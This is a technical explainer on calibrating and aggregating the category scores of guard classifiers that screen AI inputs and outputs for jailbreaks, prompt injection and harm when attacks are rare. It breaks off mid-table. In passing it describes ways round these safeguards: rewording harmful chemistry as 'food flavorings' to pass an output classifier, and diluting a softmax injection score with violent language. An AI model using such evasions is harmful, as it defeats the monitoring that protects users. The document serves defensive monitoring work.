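# Combining and calibrating the category scores of guard classifiers when attacks are rare

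## Guard classifiers, probabilities and rare attacks

A guard classifier is a model that reads the messages going into or out of an AI system and scores each one for harm or attack, so that the operator can allow the message, block it or pass it to a human reviewer. The AI system is usually a large language model, which answers in text and may also act as an agent that calls tools such as a mail client or a web browser. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. A prompt injection is text that tries to replace the operator's instructions with an attacker's, and it often appears in a web page or e-mail that the model reads on a user's behalf. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that a guard classifier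 can still stop an exchange after a jailbreak has worked, because it is separate from the model.

### Where the classifier sits

On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with such models, classifiers can scan at four points: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The threat differs from point to point. Prompt Shields, the part of Foundry that detects manipulation, checks the user's input for attacks by the user, and checks both the input and the tool's response for instructions hidden in documents.

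A classifier in front of the model has to judge a prompt before the model responds. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines how seven models answered a collection of prompts, with 41,944 answers in all. Where a prompt was labelled malicious, the answer was still safe in at least 93% of cases, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven. An operator who blocks every harmful-looking prompt therefore mostly blocks exchanges that would have ended safely. Harmful prompts and harmful responses also occur at very different rates, so moving a classifier from prompts to responses changes how rare its target is.

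A classifier that reads only the output can also miss attacks, because a harmful response may look innocent without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got a model to write about chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. Paid attackers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, though the comparison rests on two finds against thirteen. Output checks can also come late. When an application streams a response to the user, OpenAI's moderation service returns its scores only once the whole response is complete.

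### Categories that overlap

Operators usually care about more than one kind of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, from harassment to graphic violence. For each message, the model returns one overall flag. For each category, it also returns a yes or no and a category score, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the message seems to belong in that category.

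Some of these categories overlap by definition. Threatening harassment is harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so every message in the narrower category belongs to the wider one. Other overlaps come from the messages themselves. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a collection of risky requests to image generators, about one prompt in six carries two or more labels, and bloody content often appears together with terrifying content. (Images invite that sort of mixture, so the figure need not hold for chat.)

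This makes the task multi-label, meaning the classifier decides yes or no for each category separately, and a message may belong to several categories or none. In a multi-class task, exactly one class is right and the classifier has to choose it. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a family of small guard classifiers, treats both toxicity and jailbreaks as multi-label because a single attack can follow several patterns at once. It also keeps a separate safe-or-unsafe output. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, instead sorts attacks into six exclusive subtypes by testing for them in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. When a prompt shows features of several subtypes, which the paper notes can happen, the order of the tests determines its label.

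Take a guard classifier with four categories, and a message that it scores as follows:

| Category | Category score |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.30 |
| Violence | 0.20 |
| Self-harm | 0.10 |
| Fraud | 0.05 |

The message might be a page of a thriller that a user has pasted in for editing, with a threat, a ransom demand and a line of dialogue that reads like an order to the model. If the four categories were mutually exclusive, we could add their scores to get a probability of 0.65 that the message belongs to one of them, leaving 0.35 for "none of these". We can't do this in a multi-label task, because a message can be both violent and fraudulent. The four scores alone don't determine the any-category probability, which is the probability that the message belongs to at least one harmful category.

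### Probabilities and rankings

Whether 0.30 is a probability at all is a matter of calibration. A category score is calibrated if, among all messages that receive the score p, a share p really belongs to the category. In symbols, with s for the score and y = 1 for a message that belongs,

P(y = 1 | s = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, about three hundred of every thousand messages it scores at 0.30 for prompt injection should be prompt injections. Liu and colleagues use a similar definition, based on the classifier's confidence in whichever answer it gives, so a message with a harm score of 0.05 counts as a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.95. They excluded commercial moderation services from their measurements, arguing that the scores of such services can't simply be read as probabilities. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence and warns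 developers that rules built on them may need recalibration when the company upgrades the model.

Ranking quality is a separate property that depends only on whether harmful messages score higher than harmless ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful message outscores a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. For example, squaring every score turns the 0.30 above into 0.09 without affecting the AUROC, even though at most one of those numbers can be the correct probability.

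A classifier can separate attacks from harmless messages perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 0.60 to every attack and 0.40 to every harmless message. It ranks the messages perfectly, and an operator who flags everything above 0.5 makes no errors. But its probabilities are far off, because every message scored 0.60 is an attack and no message scored 0.40 is. A classifier that gives every message the same score, equal to the overall share of attacks, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling messages apart.

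Real guard classifiers show a milder version of the first case, making good decisions but giving poor probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open guard classifier, on prompts built with jailbreak techniques. It reached an F1, a common summary of decision quality, of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 34.9 percentage points on average.

This matters little to an operator who has one category and needs only one threshold, since trial and error on labelled messages will find a suitable one. It starts to matter when the operator compares 0.30 for prompt injection with 0.20 for violence, combines the two, or weighs the expected harm of letting a message through against the harm of blocking it, because all of these treat the scores as quantities on a common scale.

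### A hundred thousand messages

The operator turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging every message that scores at or above it. The example message passes if the threshold is 0.5 in each category. Lowering the thresholds to 0.25 flags it, but only for prompt injection. A threshold's performance is described by its recall, which is the share of harmful messages flagged, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages flagged. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, because each is calculated from only one kind of message.

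Precision does. It is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and it mixes the two kinds in whatever proportion the traffic contains them. That proportion, the share of messages that belong to a category, is the prevalence, or base rate. Consider 100,000 messages with a prevalence of 0.1%, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
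|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of 1,089 flagged messages, 90 are attacks, so precision is about 8%, and a reviewer reads about eleven harmless messages for every attack. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.0%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, so accuracy is not a useful measure here.

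Expressing the same result in odds shows how strong the evidence from the flag is. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. Before the classifier reads a message, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999, a logit of −6.9. After a flag, they are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, a logit of −2.4. The flag multiplies the odds by 90, which is strong evidence, but an attack is still unlikely because the initial odds were so low.

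Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through the same figures for a hypothetical defence against faked video and voice calls. With recall and false-positive rate held fixed, they get a precision of 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 0.9% when one in ten thousand is. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still give its operator mostly false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors both on how they rank prompts and on their allow-or-block decisions when the operator tolerates few false positives.

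This problem doesn't show up on a typical test set. With 50,000 attacks and 50,000 harmless messages, the classifier in the table would raise 45,000 true alarms and 500 false ones, a precision of 98.9%. Many datasets in the field have a similar balance. Attacks make up 53% of both the training and the test data of Shire and Kim. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard classifiers, human annotators judged 15,012 of 29,048 examples unsafe. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found test sets in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the data. None of the evaluations varied this share.

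The messages a classifier is meant to catch can be rarer in production traffic than in the table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress and not attacks, and OpenAI expects the estimates to change as its methods improve. At a rate of 0.05%, the classifier in the table would raise 45 true alarms and about a thousand false ones, and its precision would fall to roughly 4%.

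Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on detectors that check agents' tool-call records for signs of hijacking. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. A published monitor built on a language model had a higher AUROC, 0.930, on a different benchmark, but its built-in decision rule gave a precision of only 0.096 at the same attack rate.

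The false-positive rate therefore matters a great deal, and it can be much lower than the 1% often used as a yardstick. *Passing the Test You Trained On (2026)*, which tests detectors on the tool outputs that agents read, reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate because a deployed detector sees far more harmless outputs than injected ones. Anthropic's newer system does much better, flagging 0.05% of production traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is 50 flags per 100,000 messages, including both correct and false ones. If 100 of those messages were attacks, as in the table, 50 flags could catch at most half of them. A flag rate that low therefore allows high recall only if the target is much rarer than one message in a thousand, which seems likely for a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

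A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless messages it receives. Shire and Kim tested a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data, and it flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related messages that resembled attacks. They chose the set to provoke errors, so the result doesn't predict the rate on everyday traffic, but an operator whose customers are security engineers would see a rate closer to a third than most operators would.

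How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a flag. Ho and colleagues argue that a phone call to confirm a large transfer is worth making even if most such calls prove unnecessary. The same precision would not justify blocking routine conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes deliberately accepting many false positives. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that caught almost every question about biology and sent it to a less capable model. It knew that most of the people affected were legitimate users, but judged the possible harm catastrophic enough to justify this. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

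The operator must turn the message's four scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 into one decision, which can depend on the aggregation rule. With a threshold of 0.5, the message passes if the operator uses the largest score and is blocked if the operator uses the sum. The classifier may also have been trained on data in which half the messages were harmful. If one in a thousand is harmful in production, a score of 0.30 that was a correct probability on the training data is far too high for production traffic.

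## How a guard model produces a score for each category

Guard classifiers produce category scores in three main ways, and a score of 0.30 for violence means something different in each. Some classifiers score each category separately, and some divide a fixed total among the categories. Others are language models that write their verdict as text, from which the operator has to extract a number.

### A separate score for each category

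In the most direct design for a multi-label task, the network computes one raw number z for each category. This number can lie anywhere on the number line, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid is the inverse of the logit function, so each raw number z is the log-odds of its score, and engineers call it a logit. The message in the last section, with scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, has logits of −0.85, −1.39, −2.20 and −2.94. Each score depends only on its own logit, so all four could be close to 1, or all close to 0.

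Training gives some reason to read the results as probabilities. The usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −ln p for a message that belongs to the category and −ln(1 − p) for one that doesn't. If the network can't tell a group of training messages apart, and 30% of them belong to the category, the average penalty for the group is lowest at p = 0.30. In practice, networks are often overconfident. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard classifier that scores 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies in one pass, with a sigmoid for each. Early versions were overconfident, so the team added a term to the training penalty to counter this.

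The scores usually come from a shared language model with a small network, called a head, for each category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, by Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), describes an early version of OpenAI's moderation model with eight heads. They found that separate heads avoided interference between categories better than one larger head with eight outputs. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) also has a head for each type of risk. Its developers can add a category by training one more head, which leaves the existing scores unchanged. Going from 5 heads to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds per message.

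Ant Group's team trained each of these heads on its own mix of examples, with at most three negative examples for each positive one. They trained the head for prompt injection and jailbreaks on 106,265 attacks and 303,321 other messages, many of them harmless messages written to resemble attacks. Attacks made up 26% of this data. They are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so the head's scores will tend to be too high there.

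### Categories that compete

A softmax turns a whole set of logits into scores that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of categories. The table applies both functions to the example message. The last two columns show what happens if the violence logit rises to 2 and the others stay where they are.

| Category | Logit | Sigmoid | Softmax | Sigmoid, violence at 2 | Softmax, violence at 2 |
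|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Violence | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Self-harm | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fraud | −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Under the softmax, the score for prompt injection drops from 0.51 to 0.05, although its logit hasn't changed. A softmax is correct when exactly one category applies, and Zaratiana and colleagues use one to choose between safe and unsafe. It is a problem for overlapping categories because two scores can never both exceed 0.5. An attacker could lower the injection score by adding violent language to a prompt injection.

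A softmax over harm categories also needs a way to represent harmless messages, because its scores always add up to 1. In the example, the four scores add up to 1 even though every logit is negative. One remedy is to add a "none" category, and another is to add a separate output for whether the message is harmful at all.

Alibaba's Qwen team chose the separate output for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks a response token by token as the main model generates it. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one softmax over three risk levels (safe, controversial and unsafe) and another over the harm categories. The team trained the category output only on text labelled controversial or unsafe, so it estimates which kind of harm a text contains, assuming it contains any. It can therefore give a soup recipe a violence score of 0.90. To account for this,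 an operator could multiply the category score by the probability that the text is controversial or unsafe. If that probability is 0.01, the recipe's violence score becomes 0.009.

*PGuard* (2026), another classifier for streamed text, computes a probability distribution over a task's categories at each token and compares each unsafe category's probability with that category's threshold. Even with separate thresholds, a rise in one category's probability lowers the others.

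### A verdict written as text

To generate each token, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax, and chooses a token. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) trains such a model to write "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", a second line with the codes of the violated categories. According to Liu and colleagues, most guard classifiers built on language models also give the binary verdict first and the category afterwards.

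The written verdict is only a yes or a no, but the logits behind it contain more. An operator who can read them at the position of the verdict can compute

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)).

This equals σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses this formula and flags a message when the score reaches a threshold that the operator can set for each request. The formula leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27, "safe" 0.63 and all other tokens together 0.10, the renormalised score is 0.27/0.90 = 0.30. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) extends the method to verdicts that take several tokens. It multiplies the probabilities of a verdict's tokens and divides the product by the sum of these products over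 all possible verdicts.

Small mistakes in reading the logits can make the score wrong. The operator has to look up the probability of the token "unsafe", whether or not the model generates it. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for a later version of Inan and colleagues' model, says that developers get a score by taking the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" probability. Taken literally, this gives a score of 0.95 to a message that the model classifies as safe with 95% probability. The position of the token also matters. According to *Tutorial*, a user guide on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the first token that Llama Guard 3 generates is always whitespace, so the verdict comes one position later. The guide solves this by adding the whitespace to the prompt.

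The model chooses once between "safe" and "unsafe" for all the categories listed in the prompt, so this single score per message estimates the any-category probability. The model writes category codes only after it has written "unsafe", and at each position the codes share one softmax over the vocabulary. A probability of 0.60 for S1 at the first code position is therefore the probability that S1 is listed first. A code that is usually listed second can have a probability near zero at that position and still appear in almost every answer.

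Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found that this happens often. They had several Llama 3 models label texts with emotions and moral themes. The larger and fine-tuned models in particular put nearly all the probability on one label at each step, even when they went on to write more labels. On a set of tweets, the second most likely label at the first step was not the next label written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Guard classifiers that write lists of codes generate them in the same way, though the study did not test any.

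The operator can get a separate score for each category by asking about one category at a time. Inan and colleagues put a single category in the prompt and read the verdict's probability. During training, they had sometimes deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories listed. IBM's guard classifiers, described in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), also take one risk definition per prompt and answer "Yes" or "No". With this method, a high score for one category doesn't lower the others, but each category needs its own call to the model, so scoring a message on Llama Guard 3's 14 categories would take 14 calls.

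### The probability of a category code

Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, tried to recover category scores from the generated text itself. They compared three probabilities:

- The conditional probability of a code is its probability at the position where it appears, given everything the model has already written.
- The joint probability is the product of all token probabilities up to and including the code.
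- The marginal probability is the total probability of all outputs that contain the code anywhere.

Suppose a model calls a message unsafe with probability 1, then lists either "S1, S2" with probability 0.60 or "S2" alone with probability 0.40. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces "S1, S2". In that output, S2 has a conditional probability of 1, because it always follows S1, and a joint probability of 1 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. But both outputs contain S2, so its marginal probability is 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.

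Now let the model be less sure of the verdict, with a 20% chance of writing "safe". The two lists then have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, and the three measures for S2 separate completely:

| | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, verdict certain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| S2, verdict certain | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| S1, verdict 80% "unsafe" | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| S2, verdict 80% "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

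Only the marginal probability gives the chance that the answer contains S2. The conditional probability leaves out the uncertainty about the verdict. The joint probability includes that uncertainty, but it is also lower for S2 because S2 comes second in a list that might have left out S1. The two marginals in the last rows add up to 1.28, which can exceed 1 because the categories overlap.

Computing a marginal exactly would mean going through every possible output, and the number of outputs grows exponentially with length. Praharaj and Kasundra approximate it with a search. At each step they follow only the most likely tokens that together make up about 99% of the probability, and they drop any path whose probability falls below one in ten million.

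They tested the method on two versions of Llama Guard and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model not specially trained for moderation. Their first dataset has about 2,300 synthetic texts, each written to violate at least two or three of Llama Guard 3's categories. They kept a text only if at least two of three labelling models agreed with the intended categories. The second dataset, BeaverTails, is an existing public benchmark. In the table, "written codes" means using the model's ordinary output as is.

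| Model and dataset | F1, written codes | F1, marginal | AUROC, conditional | AUROC, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, synthetic | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 0.430 | 0.442 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3, synthetic | 0.701 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 0.418 | 0.449 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, synthetic | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.876 | 0.934 |
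| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, BeaverTails | 0.373 | 0.424 | 0.677 | 0.809 |

The marginal probability ranked best in all six comparisons. Joint probabilities did no better than conditional ones, with AUROCs within 0.002 throughout. Much of the marginal probability's advantage probably comes from the search, which can find a score for a code that the model almost wrote. Conditional and joint probabilities come from a single output, so a code that the model didn't write has no score.

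The improvement in F1 is smaller, and Llama Guard 3 still reaches only 0.449 on BeaverTails. Every text in the synthetic set is harmful, so the results there test how well the scores identify a harmful text's categories and can't show how well they separate harmful messages from harmless ones. Praharaj and Kasundra didn't measure calibration, so a marginal probability of 0.30 may be far from the true frequency. They also warn that the search may be too slow for real-time use because it follows many paths for each message.

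### Guards without a usable score

Wang and Li argue that Qwen3Guard can't offer an adjustable threshold for tuning its sensitivity. Its generative version writes a structured answer that begins with the word "Safety", followed by the verdict and the categories, so the logits of the first token carry no information about the verdict. Operators can only choose between a strict setting, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose one, which treats it as safe.

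Whether strict or loose mode scores higher depends on the dataset. In the Qwen team's tests, the largest generative model had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode on prompts from the Aegis benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it had 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. An operator whose policy lies between the two modes can't apply it with the written labels alone.

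But Wang and Li's argument applies only to reading the *first* token. The verdict comes a little later, and an operator who runs the open model could compare the logits of the three possible answers at that position, much as one does for Llama Guard 3 after the whitespace. Wang and Li don't test how good the resulting score would be. Their argument also doesn't apply to Qwen3Guard-Stream, which computes probabilities for its risk levels directly.

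Sometimes the software around a classifier discards the score. Mozilla.ai maintains a library that gives many guard classifiers a common interface. According to its documentation page *Llama Guard*, the library returns the verdict and category codes for Llama Guard 3 but leaves the score empty, although the model computes the necessary logits. A hosted service that returns only text also omits the score, and the operator can't recover it. Guards that write out their reasoning first have a different problem, because by the time they reach the verdict, its probability is often almost 0 or 1.

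A model can also write a number as part of its answer. Under the instructions printed in *FlexGuard* (2026), a model scores each category of harm against a rubric and reports the highest score. Any response relevant to a harmful topic gets at least 21 points, unless it is a refusal or purely abstract. This score measures severity, so dividing it by its maximum doesn't produce a probability. A response that is clearly harmful can still deserve a low score if the harm is mild. The instructions also require a separate confidence between 0 and 1.

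### What a score of 0.30 means

Suppose that an operator sees 0.30 next to "violence". If the classifier is well calibrated for the data it learned from, the number has one of these meanings:

| Source of the number | What 0.30 estimates |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid for violence | The chance that the message is violent |
| Softmax over harm categories only | The chance that violence is the right label, if the message is harmful and has only one label |
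| "Unsafe" verdict with all categories in the prompt | The chance that the message is harmful in any way |
| "Unsafe" verdict with only violence in the prompt | The chance that the message is violent |
| Conditional probability of the violence code | The chance that this code comes next in the answer |
| Marginal probability of the violence code | The chance that the answer contains this code |

The last two rows give the probability that the model writes a category's code. They are good estimates of the probability that the message belongs to that category only if the model writes the code about as often as the code is right.

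Scores from commercial services are harder to interpret because the operator usually can't see how the service computes them. Inan and colleagues treat the category scores of most moderation services as probabilities, but Liu and colleagues doubt that they are. The *OpenAI Moderation* page in Mozilla.ai's library documentation describes OpenAI's scores as calibrated probabilities but gives no measurements to support this.

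An operator can still use such scores to rank messages within one category, as long as the service keeps the same model version. But a score of 0.30 for violence may not mean the same probability of a violation as a score of 0.30 for self-harm. The operator needs labelled messages from both categories to check.

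## Rules that turn category scores into one decision

An aggregation rule takes all the category scores of a message and returns one score or one decision. The choice of rule can decide whether a borderline message is blocked, because the same scores can be compatible with either decision. The thriller page scores 0.30 for prompt injection, 0.20 for violence, 0.10 for self-harm and 0.05 for fraud. At a threshold of 0.5, an operator who uses the largest score lets the page through. An operator who instead combines the scores as if the categories were independent gets 0.52 and blocks it.

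### Bounds on the any-category probability

Suppose for now that the scores p_1, …, p_n are correct probabilities for this message. A message that belongs to any one category is harmful, so the any-category probability is at least as large as each score, and therefore at least as large as the largest. Adding up the scores counts every harmful message at least once, and more than once if it belongs to several categories, so the any-category probability is at most the sum. It also can't exceed 1. Together,

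max(p_1, …, p_n) ≤ P(any category) ≤ min(1, p_1 + … + p_n).

For the thriller page, the bounds are 0.30 and 0.65. In a hypothetical set of a thousand messages with exactly these scores, 300 are prompt injections, 200 are violent, 100 concern self-harm and 50 are fraudulent. The number of harmful messages is 300 if all the violent, self-harm and fraudulent ones are also prompt injections, and 650 if no message belongs to two categories.

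The overlap decides where the truth lies. For two categories,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The share of messages that contain both prompt injection and violence can be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, so the probability that a message contains at least one of them ranges from 0.50 down to 0.30. If the two are independent, the overlap is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and the probability is 0.44. If their correlation is 0.5, the overlap is 0.15 and the probability is 0.35.

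How the categories depend on each other is determined by the source of the classifier's uncertainty. The uncertainty may be about whether the thriller page is fiction. Say there is a 70% chance that it is, in which case no category applies. If it isn't fiction, it is certainly a prompt injection, and it is also violent with probability 2/3, about self-harm with probability 1/3 and fraudulent with probability 1/6. These probabilities produce exactly the four scores above, and the any-category probability is 0.30, the lower bound. In other cases the uncertainty is only about which category a clearly harmful message belongs to, such as fraud or harassment. Then the probability is divided between the categories, and the sum of the scores is closer to the true any-category probability.

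Sometimes the category definitions determine how to combine scores. OpenAI's threatening harassment category lies entirely within harassment, so the larger of the two probabilities is exactly the right combined score for that pair. In Inan and colleagues' policy for Llama Guard, the criminal planning category covers only messages that can't be read as violating any other category, so its probability should be added to the combined probability of the others.

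Measured overlaps suggest that positive dependence is common. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine datasets with 15 harm categories, and 35% of the unsafe conversations fell into more than one. How strongly such an overlap indicates dependence depends on prevalence. If the 15 categories were equally common and independent, 29% of unsafe messages would fall into more than one category in a dataset where half the messages are unsafe, but only 0.7% would in traffic where each category has a prevalence of 0.1%. If harmful messages in production overlap anywhere near as often as the relabelled conversations did, their categories are far from independent.

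### The maximum and separate thresholds

The simplest rule uses the largest category score as the score of the message:

s = max(s_1, …, s_n).

Inan and colleagues used the maximum category score to compare moderation services that return only category scores. They reasoned that a service flags a message if it flags it for any category. This is correct for decisions, because the maximum reaches a threshold exactly when at least one score does. They also call the maximum a probability score, but it is the lower bound on the probability that a message belongs to at least one category. It equals that probability only if every message in the other categories also belongs to the top-scoring one.

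A more flexible version gives each category its own threshold t_i:

flag the message if s_i ≥ t_i for at least one category i.

This rule makes no assumption about dependence because it doesn't estimate the any-category probability. It does assume that the operator can judge each category separately, so it ignores evidence spread across categories. For example, four scores of 0.45 all fall below thresholds of 0.5, although the any-category probability would be 0.91 if the categories were independent.

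Alibaba's PGuard, which checks text while the main model generates it, divides 29 categories among nine classifiers and uses separate thresholds for each category. It flags a prompt or response if any category's score reaches its threshold. The team tuned the thresholds on held-out data, separately for prompts and responses and for text with and without images, so a version that handles images has 4 × 29 = 116 thresholds. The values listed in *PGuard* range from 0.10 to 0.99. One version flags a response at a score of 0.21 or higher for property crimes such as theft and fraud, but only at 0.97 or higher for drug crimes. For content that worsens psychological distress, the same version has a threshold of 0.47 for prompts and 0.99 for responses.

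Such large differences suggest that PGuard's raw scores don't share a common scale and a single threshold would work badly. But some of the spread may be noise from categories with few validation examples. In another version, 20 of the 29 thresholds for prompts with images are exactly 0.10. This is the smallest value in the list and looks like the lower limit of the search.

Each of PGuard's nine classifiers divides a total probability of 1 among its categories. A text that scores 0.35 for theft and 0.35 for financial crime would therefore fall below a threshold of 0.5 for each category and be allowed through, even though the classifier gives a 70% probability to some kind of crime. An operator could catch such texts by adding up the unsafe scores within each classifier.

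The any-category rule also works on written labels. In Mo and colleagues' system, a router model selects which of five specialised classifiers read a message, and the system reports every category that any of them returns. Because the classifiers return labels, not scores, the system can't combine weak evidence from two of them to flag a message. If the router selects no classifier, the message counts as safe.

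### Why the highest calibrated score is not calibrated

It might seem that calibrating every category would at least make the maximum trustworthy. Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, a study of classifiers that choose among very many labels, give a small counterexample. There are two kinds of message, equally common, and two categories:

| | Category 1: score | Category 1: true share | Category 2: score | Category 2: true share |
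|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of message | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second kind of message | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both categories are calibrated. Every message scores 0.7 in category 1, and on average (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 of the messages belong to it. The category 2 scores match the true shares exactly. For the first kind of message, the highest score is 0.9, from category 2, and it is correct. For the second kind, the highest score is 0.7, from category 1, but only 60% of these messages belong to category 1.

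Taking the maximum causes the error. Category 1 has the highest score only when category 2 scores low, and in this example those are the messages where category 1 is overestimated. The 0.7 was right on average over all messages because category 1 is underestimated on the other half, which taking the maximum leaves out. The problem can get worse with many categories, because the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be one that came out too high.

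The example also shows that the bounds derived above can fail. If every category 2 message of the second kind also belongs to category 1, the any-category probability for that kind is 0.6, which is less than its largest score. The bounds hold when each score is correct among messages that have the same score in every category. Calibrating one category at a time doesn't guarantee this.

A practical remedy is to recalibrate after the selection. Ullah and colleagues fitted a single increasing function to the scores of the top-ranked labels, which brought their calibration error close to zero across the models and datasets tested. The equivalent for a guard classifier is to compute the maximum category score for each message in a set labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a function that maps this maximum to the observed share of harmful messages.

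### Noisy-OR

If the categories are independent, the probability that none applies is the product of the separate probabilities that each doesn't. The any-category probability is then

P(any category) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

This is the noisy-OR rule. For the thriller page, it gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.52. Noisy-OR uses all the scores, unlike the maximum, and its result always lies within the bounds.

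Noisy-OR assumes that the uncertainty left after the classifier has processed the message is independent across categories. If one uncertainty, such as whether the page is fiction, affects several categories, noisy-OR counts it several times and the result is too high. In that story, the correct answer was 0.30. If some category clearly applies and the only uncertainty is which one, noisy-OR is too low.

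Small scores add up quickly. A message that scores 0.03 in each of 29 categories gets 1 − 0.97^29 = 0.59. This would be correct if the categories were independent and each 0.03 were accurate. But a classifier that never scores below 0.03, even for a soup recipe, would send every message over a threshold of 0.5. Noisy-OR therefore needs good calibration at the low end, where nearly all harmless messages lie. (With separate thresholds, too, false alarms grow with the number of categories.)

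### Weighted sums and what they count twice

A weighted sum gives each category a number of points:

S = w_1 s_1 + … + w_n s_n, and flag the message if S ≥ t.

With all weights equal to 1, S is the upper bound on the any-category probability, and the two are equal only if no message belongs to two categories. If w_i is instead the harm done by a violation in category i, and the harms of several violations add up, then S is the expected harm of letting the message through. This holds whether or not the violations are independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

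Spam filters have long used sums of this kind. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, applies hundreds of rules to an e-mail and adds up the points of those that match. Seewald's *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning* describes version 2.63, which had more than 500 hand-written rules and a default threshold of 5 points. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of weights by repeated mutation and selection, had fitted the points to a large collection of mail. Extra rules used the output of a statistical filter that learned from the user's own mail. For example, one rule matched when this filter estimated the probability of spam at below 5%.

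Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, reproduces the report for one message, which scored 10.2 points:

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Link to an address on a first blocklist | 4.1 |
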